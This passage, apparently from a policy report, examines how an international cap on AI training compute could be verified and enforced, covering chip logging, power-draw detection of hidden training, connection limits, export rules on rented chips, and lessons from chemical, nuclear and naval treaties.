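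The operator has to keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcript that explains each one. Training is nearly deterministic, so repeating part of a run from an honest transcript should produce weights very close to those the chip recorded. Shavit conjectures that an operator would find it very hard to fake a transcript that passes this test. The inspectors also look for physical tampering, because a state with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its electronic protections.

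The number of chips to inspect follows from the same reasoning as Baker's formula for missing chips, with one more factor:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (M/N) × (1 − e^(−fT)))

Here M of the N chips take part in the run, p is again the desired probability of catching it, f is the number of snapshots each chip takes per day, and T is the length of the run in days. The new factor, 1 − e^(−fT), is the chance that a chip in the run recorded at least one snapshot. Snapshots taken before the run passed the limit don't prove a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit and sets T to the length of the run's second half. Inspectors who want to catch a run earlier can set their own trigger lower.

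The formula gives small samples if we use Shavit's rate of one snapshot every ten days, a 90% chance of detection, and the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 as N. If 100,000 chips ran for 35 days past the limit, inspectors would need to examine about 470 chips worldwide. If a million chips ran for 3.5 days, inspectors would need to examine about 160, because more chips would carry evidence. Inspectors could therefore prove a fast run easily afterwards but would struggle to catch it in time. Small runs need far more inspections. Shavit estimated that finding every run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month, among 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 checks a year, or about 232 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

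The scheme is also limited because owners use AI chips for other jobs, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a neural network. Until somebody solved this, some chips would have to be exempt from the logging firmware, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that owners submitted to it. Manufacturers had also sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features.

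### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a broader version of the same idea, called compute accounting. The operator declares everything its chips did, inspectors check the declarations, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-days. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days in a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out such a run. For a million chips the figure is 99%, and if the limit is also lowered to 10²⁴ FLOP it is 99.99%, which is more complete than the records most organisations keep.

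Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use to bill their customers, and these records could be used for such accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling chips, classes the records as usable now. But each set of records covers only one provider, and companies that run their own chips are left out. A government might also help its companies falsify the records.

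Inspectors could test the records by repeating a random sample of the declared work. Repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. The operator won't want to hand over its data and model, so the repetition would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve. Small differences in hardware also prevent training from being exactly reproducible, so inspectors would have to decide how close a match to accept. Ansari lists proof-of-training protocols as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

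Ansari gives the same rating to on-chip meters that would count a chip's operations. The H100 already has such counters, but they were designed for debugging and software can access them. The H100 can also produce cryptographic proof of what software it is running, but not yet for a job spread over many chips, which is how developers train large models. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such governance features, and another four years to get them into wide enough use.

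Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour a secure processor beside each AI chip that would monitor the data going in and out and block forbidden computations. If it worked, it would largely solve the timing problem, because the chip would stop the run itself. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. Ansari reports that the researchers behind the design expect early versions to compromise on security.

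### Measuring the power supply

An inspector who can't trust the chip can measure it from outside. Several studies published between June and November 2026 tested how much an inspector can learn from power measurements.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors that chips already have, which report power, temperature and similar quantities. The operator's software reads those sensors, so a cheating operator could replay old readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of probe in a different way. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied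 what a single meter could detect for a whole data centre.

| Study | Evidence | Overall result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | On-chip sensors, nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip, 1,610 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy on undisguised work | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected |
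| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre meter | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | As little as 27% in five minutes, at least 87% over a day |

The results are not directly comparable. Kimpson's recordings leave out the type of disguise that gave the two earlier studies the most trouble, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector.

Gargiulo and Kulp worked with 17 openly available language models and 25 other kinds of job. Training stood out because the current drops briefly in each step while the chip updates the weights, a phase that depends on memory speed. They tried four ways to disguise training, and all four left some sign of it and slowed it by 28% to 69%. With that slowdown, the 35-day run on 100,000 chips would take between 48 and 113 days.

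The data-centre meter relies on a slower rhythm. In a large run, thousands of chips compute together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The building's power rises and falls with them. Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down, and found that a meter taking two readings a second would be enough. Only one disguise defeated the program over short periods, and in small-scale training it required 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model.

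But the power readings came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre. The detector also looks for a regular cycle, so other jobs with a similar cycle would set it off. The daily figure in the table corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At a thousand sites, that would mean about one false alarm a day, which inspectors could handle.

Kimpson's single-chip study tested whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared, rather than whether it was training. The verifier first records the chip's current during each kind of declared work, then raises an alarm when the current departs from those recordings, so the method needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, some as short as five seconds, among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

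An alarm from this monitor means "undeclared", and the cause may be innocent. The monitor raised an alarm almost continuously during undeclared jobs that had nothing to do with AI. The operator therefore has to declare every kind of work, and the verifier has to record it. When Kimpson left out the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, the monitor flagged all of that stage. With a reference made from a few minutes of one day's work, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

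Those failures are noticeable, but if the operator secretly trains while the verifier is making the recordings, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. A verifier can test for this by running known training and checking that the alarm sounds, although Kimpson found that ordinary training doesn't reveal every monitor compromised this way. Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar problem when they compare warheads with a reference item, because they must first establish that the reference is genuine.

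Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it with the chip idle. At the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, so inspectors might safely ignore isolated alarms, but nobody has tested this on a cluster. Kimpson's test used one chip and a model of 168 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

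### Can a power meter measure how much computing took place?

Enforcing a cap on FLOP requires measuring how much computation a chip did as well as classifying it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfectly accurate power meter could not rule out. It expresses this amount, β, as a share of the most work the chip could do in the period using the declared number format.

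The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the cost varied about 25-fold, mainly with the precision of the numbers. Even when the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the cost can be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An honest operator might have paid the higher cost, so the verifier must accept a reading that high. A dishonest one could spend the difference on something else. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free, so β is the smaller of two limits:

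- energy: h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + overhead
- time: (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the two energy figures above, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use, 0.51 picojoules. The overhead term, about 0.26, covers uncertainty about power that does no computing, such as idle draw. The speed ratio γ is 2, because hidden work in 8-bit format can run twice as fast as 16-bit work. The worst case comes at h = 0.42, where both limits give 1.16. A meter alone therefore can't rule out hidden work that exceeds the chip's entire declared capacity. The bound is pessimistic, but in a test the researchers hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity with a matching power total.

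If the verifier has enough access to repeat the declared work and measure the resources it uses, the bound β falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.071 if we also assume that hidden work resembles the realistic AI computations that were measured, and to 0.059 with a tighter estimate of the overhead. But β stays near 1 unless the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing that from outside is ready for use.

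If the 0.059 share also held for a site with a million H100s, the operator could hide up to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 days. Power readings are much better for detecting training than for adding up FLOP, so inspectors enforcing a treaty would have to use them to detect runs and find another way to measure their size.

### Limiting the connections

A treaty could also require some clusters to be built so that they are physically poor at training. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data at every step, whereas a chip answering a question sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links between them and a very slow link to everything outside. These chips could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not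 need to see the operator's code.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows such limits on connection speed, and limits on numerical precision to separate AI from other work. Where no method gives enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors or approved instruments must confirm that they stay off. Inspecting the chips is then somewhat like inspecting a missile silo, because their state is easy to see and slow to reverse without being noticed.

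The weak point is training spread over many small groups of chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of around 5,000 chips could work together on a large training run. Ansari also found no analysis of how slow the links must be to stop frontier training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing, much of which also needs fast connections.

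*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the boundary of the data centre rather than its internal connections. Devices on every cable crossing the boundary would compute hashes of all traffic in and out. The operator would keep the traffic, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. The verifier could then choose records at random and have the declared work rerun in a secure facility to check them. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there was.

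The device is meant to stop the operator from getting the finished model, or its answers, out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the hidden run itself. The design depends on other people to search the site for secret transmitters and to repeat the declared work accurately. It also can't remove messages hidden in the content of ordinary requests. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have published only a specification.

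### When monitoring feeds on itself

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues that more accurate monitoring, the goal of much of the technical work, can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other side monitor it, and assumes that both governments value the advance warning enough to accept some monitoring.

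To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. If the cluster also serves intelligence agencies and commercial customers, the answers would reveal how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and how its leading laboratory organises its work. Even a series of narrow reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

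Governments that fear spying will restrict inspectors' access. This leaves doubt about compliance, and the officials and politicians whose consent the treaty needs can use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which renews the fear of spying. Daley thinks AI speeds up this cycle because it makes it easier both to detect cheating and to extract secrets from the same data.

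The power studies support part of this argument. In the β calculation, on-site checking helped most when it repeated the operator's own work, which exposes the data the chip processed. Kimpson's method requires the verifier to witness every kind of work a site does. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and even the weights of AI models.

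Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer the treaty requires from everything else the instruments could reveal, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Before governments adopt a system, a technical body would test what leaks when someone asks it many questions or combines its answers with other sources. Daley also wants agreed limits on how long the monitor keeps data.

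Some existing designs move in this direction. In the network device, a passive optical splitter lets the operator see every signal that goes to the verifier and confirm that only hashes leave. Slower power meters may also help. Gargiulo and Kulp cut the number of readings per second 256-fold with little loss of accuracy, and the data-centre meter would need only two a second. Fewer readings probably reveal fewer secrets, although none of the power studies measured how much their readings would reveal.

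Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, which is far from verifying a treaty between rival states. Daley calls it conjecture that monitoring of large clusters can be filterable against a state adversary. A filter would not bind a rival's intelligence service, which could combine a report with satellite images, hiring patterns and power consumption. Checking the filter would also be a kind of monitoring, and Daley expects his proposals to slow the cycle without ending it.

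## Who is bound when private firms own what is capped?

Each government that signed the Washington Naval Treaty could scrap its own battleships. Companies own most AI chips, so a government that signed a compute cap would be promising that those companies will obey it.

### What a government needs before it can keep its promise

A treaty binds states. To pass the duty on to a company, a government needs domestic law that lets it set a limit, send in inspectors and, in some cases, pay for what it takes away. Many governments don't have such a law.

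In September 2026, Thailand wanted to halt work on 49 data centres while it wrote rules on their use of power and water, but it could only ask the companies to stop. In Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts* (2026), the head of the state planning agency says "we don't have the power" to suspend the projects, although The Straits Times' *Thailand freezes 49 data centres as resource fears escalate* (2026) describes them as suspended. Companies that carried on risked slower permits and more expensive power connections. Thailand had so few laws on data centres that a developer could register one as a warehouse.

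Whether a government must compensate firms depends on what the treaty caps. The American constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. An order to destroy lawfully bought chips would probably count as a taking, while a ban on certain training runs looks more like ordinary regulation, which usually needs no payment. Buying out a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would have cost about $60 billion at that year's price of about $31,000 for an H100, although newer chips cost less for the same performance.

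Inspecting a commercial data centre involves more parties' secrets than inspecting a missile base, where one government decides what inspectors may see. The data centre's operator has secrets, and so do the developer whose model is on the chips and the other customers, who may include banks, hospitals and the armed forces. The operator can't waive its customers' rights to confidentiality, so even a willing company may have to refuse an inspector.

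### Servers in Thailand, a developer in China

A company in Singapore can own a data centre in Thailand and rent its chips to a developer in China. If a treaty gave each country a quota of chips, it would need a rule for which country's quota these chips count towards.

The White House described a case of this kind in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of copying an American model to build its Kimi K3, according to *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. He also said that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, "likely to train its AI models". In November Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Hindustan Times without qualification that Moonshot had trained K3 there. Neither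 account includes the owner or number of the servers.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that since October 2023 American rules had barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rules did not say whether that included chips that a Chinese company only rented, so renting had seemed legal. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of these chips. IFP forecast that Southeast Asia would have about 75% of China's overseas AI computing by the end of 2026, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026).

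### The American rule of November 2026

The American response is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose own headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s would exceed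 it, as would four racks of 72 chips of the kind Moonshot reportedly used in Thailand.

This is a tight limit on the most advanced training. At the speed assumed earlier, 757 H100s would need more than twelve years for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but they would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues in about 46 days. The threshold applies to each data centre, or group of linked data centres, not to the total one customer rents. A Chinese developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without triggering it, provided it did not link them for one job.

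The other provisions deal with ways around the threshold:

- If a data centre begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, the rule treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to obtain one, which is until 17 February 2027.
- The supplier must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. BIS will presume that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre won't provide the information.
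- Middlemen are covered too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule includes customers that train or provide models for restricted companies.
- Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the exemption excludes any system that generates new content.

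The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), this could give American cloud companies an advantage there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

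BIS therefore looks at the nationality of the user, the host and the owner for different purposes, with odd results. An American company can import chips for its data centre in Bangkok without the new Thai licence, but it still needs permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. If it rents the same chips to the same customers from Texas, the rule doesn't apply, because nobody has exported anything.

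It is also unclear whether BIS had the power to do this. For years it told cloud companies that selling computing time was not an export. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services, which Congress has not passed. BIS now says that the 2023 rule already covered a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power, and it invites companies to report past violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past rentals "contestable". A government that signed a compute treaty would want to settle this question in legislation first.

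Even so, the rule had quick effects abroad. By 26 November Nvidia had paused server shipments to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to a Financial Times report that The Thaiger summarises. Malaysia's trade minister said companies wanting to stay in the market must follow the American rules, and Singapore planned to negotiate access for its own companies. China objected and indicated it might retaliate, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. On 23 November the United States also restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, and its Bangkok subsidiary, as 聯合新聞網's *美國收緊AI晶片管制* reports.

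None of the host governments had agreed to the rule. It had leverage over companies in their territory because those companies want more American-designed chips, and the stated penalty for existing data centres that don't get a licence is "future export restrictions". A company that already has all the chips it needs would lose less from that penalty. A treaty could fill this gap by giving the host government its own duty to act.

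### Counting by owner, host or user

A treaty with national quotas would have to choose one of these rules, or combine them.

| Chips count against the quota of | Moonshot's rented Thai servers would count for | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's country | The country of the data-centre company | A state with a full quota rents from foreign companies |
| The host country | Thailand | Developers move to countries with unused quotas |
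| The user's country | China | Developers rent through front companies, or briefly |

Counting chips by owner is simple in principle because companies already list their assets. But five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and all their chips would count against the American quota, including those in Asia and any rented to Chinese developers. A company can also shift chips to another country's quota by selling them to a foreign investor and leasing them back, without moving the hardware.

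Counting by host country suits inspectors best, because a building stays where it is and the local government can send police to it. The risk is that countries with little AI industry would rent out their quotas, much as some countries register foreign merchant ships under their flags. Host counting also fails wherever a host stays outside the treaty.

Counting by user comes closest to measuring how much computing a Chinese or American developer can command, which is what a rival government worries about. It also needs the most information, and the count changes by the hour. Renting 100,000 H100s for 35 days, long enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, averages out to fewer than 10,000 chips over a year, so a user quota would have to limit peak use as well as average use.

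Mixing the rules carelessly would be worse than choosing a poor one. If Thailand counted only chips owned by Thai companies and Singapore counted only chips on its own soil, a Singaporean company's data centre in Thailand would appear in neither total. If the two countries swapped rules, it would be counted twice.

Arms controllers have faced a similar problem with equipment kept abroad. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe counted American tanks in Germany as American. A 1999 revision gave each country a national ceiling on its own equipment and a territorial ceiling on all equipment in its territory, including foreign equipment. The revision never took effect, for political reasons. The same approach would work for chips if each data centre appeared in both the owner's and the host's accounts, and the two declarations had to match.

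A limit on training runs could then cover the user. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP applies to everyone, so nobody has to decide whose quota a run uses, but some government must still have the power to stop the run. In the Thai case that would be Thailand, whatever the developer's nationality. The host country's inspectors would still need to learn what the chips were doing.

Some cases don't need an allocation rule. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) covers a Bloomberg report that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers inside China with chips that the United States bans there. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, the host and the user are both Chinese, and the problem is smuggling.

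### How inspectors got into private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can apply a treaty to plants they don't own. Article VII requires each member to make it a crime for companies and individuals to do what the treaty forbids the state to do. Each member also sets up a national authority that collects declarations from companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body, sends the inspectors.

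The treaty groups dangerous chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no commercial use. Each country may have at most one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine and protection, including what private laboratories hold. Private firms may own these chemicals, but countries can easily keep to the national limit because hardly any firm wants them.

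For other chemicals, a plant has to declare its work above one amount and accept routine inspections above another, which may be higher.

| Type of chemical | Example | Declaration, tonnes a year | Inspection, tonnes a year | Minimum notice | Normal maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, ingredients for weapons | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 | 10 | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3, made in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 | 200 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
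| Other organic chemicals | Urea, used in fertiliser | 200 | 200 | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The limits for some especially toxic Schedule 2 chemicals are lower, and so is the declaration limit for organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. For the last two rows, the treaty also limits the inspections a country must accept each year to three plus 5% of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 100 sites gets at most eight inspections a year. One with 1,000 gets at most 20, so each plant there would be inspected at most once every 50 years on average.

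Inspectors must also accept "managed access", which the treaty describes most fully for inspections that one member demands of another. The inspected side may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample tests to the presence or absence of listed chemicals, and ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. The inspected government must still try to show by other means that whatever it hid is not used to break the treaty.

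The treaty lets members take account of their own constitutional rules on property and searches. Under the American implementing law of 1998, a company can insist on a warrant and sue the government for losses if inspectors leak its secrets. The law also bars samples from leaving the United States and lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security, an exception the treaty doesn't contain. Other governments could copy this exception, and a similar clause in a compute treaty could exempt the most important data centres.

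Industry helped write these rules. During the 1980s, chemical trade associations from the United States, Western Europe and Japan advised the negotiators in Geneva. Governments and companies tested inspections at working plants before the text was final, and in 1989 officials and company representatives from dozens of countries met in Canberra to discuss the treaty. When the US Senate considered ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied for it. The treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members, and the association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports.

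Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, choosing from roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection. So private ownership and trade secrets don't rule out a treaty, though its inspection procedures wouldn't transfer directly to data centres.

Chemical inspectors can look for a short list of substances, and chemical production, unlike computation, leaves residues in pipes and drains. With 120 hours' notice, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete about fourteen runs of 10²⁴ FLOP before inspectors arrived. A chemical plant's secrets belong mostly to the company that runs it, so that company can negotiate what to cover. A cloud operator would have to negotiate on behalf of customers who were not taking part.

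Few chemical companies wanted to make nerve gas, so the treaty banning it mainly required them to file paperwork and accept visits. A strict compute cap would forbid the product that the leading AI companies are competing to build, so they are less likely to help write the rules.

### Privately run nuclear plants

IAEA safeguards are a better guide to continuous monitoring. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency makes its agreement with the state, which must keep accounts of all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory. Operators, public or private, report to the state, and the state reports to the IAEA. Inspectors check the accounts against the material at the plant.

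The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, within three months if it is still in used reactor fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

Commercial secrecy was a serious obstacle to inspecting centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium in fast-spinning cylinders. Urenco, one of the main operators, belongs to the British and Dutch governments and two German energy companies, and its centrifuge design is valuable to competitors and to anyone who wants a bomb. In the early 1980s the countries with this technology agreed on a compromise with the inspectors. Most monitoring takes place outside the centrifuge halls, but inspectors may also enter the halls a limited number of times a year, between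 four and twelve at a plant of moderate size. The operator must let them in within two hours of a request, which is too little time to rebuild the pipework to hide signs of enrichment for weapons.

Short-notice inspections would suit the clusters with slow outside connections that Scher and Thiergart describe, because an operator would need time to rewire them. Such visits would do little to verify what ordinary clusters compute, because operators can change software in less than two hours.

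Nuclear accounting also offers a model for rented chips. Safeguards apply where the material is, whoever owns it. Japanese utilities own about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which about 36 tonnes are in Britain and France, where plants extracted it from Japanese fuel. Under voluntary guidelines that nine countries adopted in 1997, each reports the civilian plutonium on its territory, how much of that belongs to foreigners, and how much of its own is abroad. Anyone can compare the British and Japanese reports. A compute treaty would need to match two accounts in the same way, although computing time changes hands far more often than plutonium.

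The nuclear industry was easier to bring under such a system because operators already needed a state licence before they could build a reactor, so inspection became one more condition of the licence. Data centres began as ordinary commercial buildings, and governments would have to impose conditions on companies that are already running them.

### What AI companies have to do now

AI companies currently have some legal duties and have made a larger number of promises, but none of these caps compute. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators in its work. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could learn far more than outsiders could from a power meter, but a company that invites them can also ask them to leave.

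Later that month President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as Associated Press and Forbes reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its signatories include the leading chip designer and several of the largest chip owners, but not Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which rent out vast amounts of computing power. Illinois has put audits into law. A state can regulate companies that do business there, but only the federal government could carry out an international treaty for the whole country.

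The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess and reduce the dangers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate the model, ask for access to source code, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

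These European Commission powers depend on where a company sells, rather than on who owns, hosts or uses the compute. An American or Chinese developer that offers a model in Europe must comply wherever it trained the model. If the developer keeps the model for its own use outside Europe, the Commission has little power over the developer, although training the model may have taken just as much compute.

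## What does a ceiling mean when the hardware is replaced every few years?

A quota on AI chips would limit a stock that turns over quickly, however governments divide it. The negotiators of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty expected a battleship to serve for about twenty years, and they wrote rules for replacing it into the treaty. An AI chip may leave service after five years or nine, and by then newer chips will be several times faster.

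### How the naval treaty handled replacement

Under the Washington treaty, as reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States, a navy could replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion and could start building the replacement after 17. For the first ten years, from 12 November 1921, the parties could start almost no capital ships, a pause that became known as the naval holiday. Britain could still build two, and France and Italy could each start new ones in 1927, 1929 and 1931.

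A replacement ship had to fit within the country's total tonnage and the limits on each ship's size and guns. The country had to start disabling the old ship by the day the new one was complete. If construction fell behind schedule, it had to start disabling the old ship within four years of laying the new keel, so a navy couldn't keep both by building slowly.

The treaty also mostly stopped countries from getting around its limits by modernising old ships. They could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against torpedoes and aircraft to each ship, but with a few exceptions they could not change the side armour or main guns.

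Each government also had to tell the others which ship it was replacing, how large the new one was, and when it authorised, laid down and completed it. The American allowance was enough for fifteen ships of the maximum size. Replacing each after 20 years would have meant starting three ships every four years, so the other navies had little to keep track of.

The London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the holiday on building battleships. The parties gave up their right to start replacements from 1931 to 1936.

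### How long does an AI chip last?

The answer depends on whether we ask when chips break, how accountants spread their cost, or when owners stop finding them worth running.

Chips rarely break for good. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from Delta, an American research supercomputer, whose operators replaced six cards in total. They replaced its 448 A100 chips at a rate of 0.36% a year over 895 days, and its 608 H100s at 0.82% a year over 146 days. The H100 figure is based on only two broken cards, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3%.

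People also cite a failure rate of 9% a year, which comes from Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, when faulty chips and chip memory stopped the work 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions, and that most memory errors clear after a restart. Cloud companies withdrew Nvidia's K80, V100 and P100 when the chips were about seven to nine years old, and according to Zeoli they withdrew none of them because it had stopped working.

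Company accounts give chips shorter useful lives. Accountants spread a machine's cost over the years they expect it to be useful, which is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year on a four-year schedule and $5,000 a year on an eight-year one. The longer schedule raises reported profit even though the chip is the same.

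The large cloud companies disagree about how many years to depreciate their servers over. In June 2026 the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported that Microsoft and Alphabet used six years, and that Amazon had cut its period from six years to five because AI technology was advancing so fast. It also reported six years for Meta, but Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness*, cites Meta's annual report as giving 5.5 years for most servers. Meta had lengthened the period in January 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion.

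The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that such schedules were too long, and estimated that the largest technology companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, replied in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. A month earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a Berlin conference that the working life of its chips had risen from about four years to eight or more, according to iXBT's *Nvidia* (2026). Huang sells the chips, so he has an interest in buyers believing this.

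Rajgopal thinks an old chip that still works does not prove that a company's accounts are right or that its investment paid off. The accounts matter less for arms control than for investors, because a company can write a chip's value down to zero and keep using it. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that Meta would probably do this.

An owner may still retire a working chip because a newer one does more work per watt. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, by Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, implies that a new leading chip does about five times as much work per unit of electricity as one from five years earlier. How an owner responds depends on what is in short supply.

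- If chips are scarce, the old ones keep running. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $1,000 a year, a small sum beside the depreciation in Rajgopal's example. Once the owner has paid for the chip, it is worth running for as long as it earns more than the power and upkeep cost.
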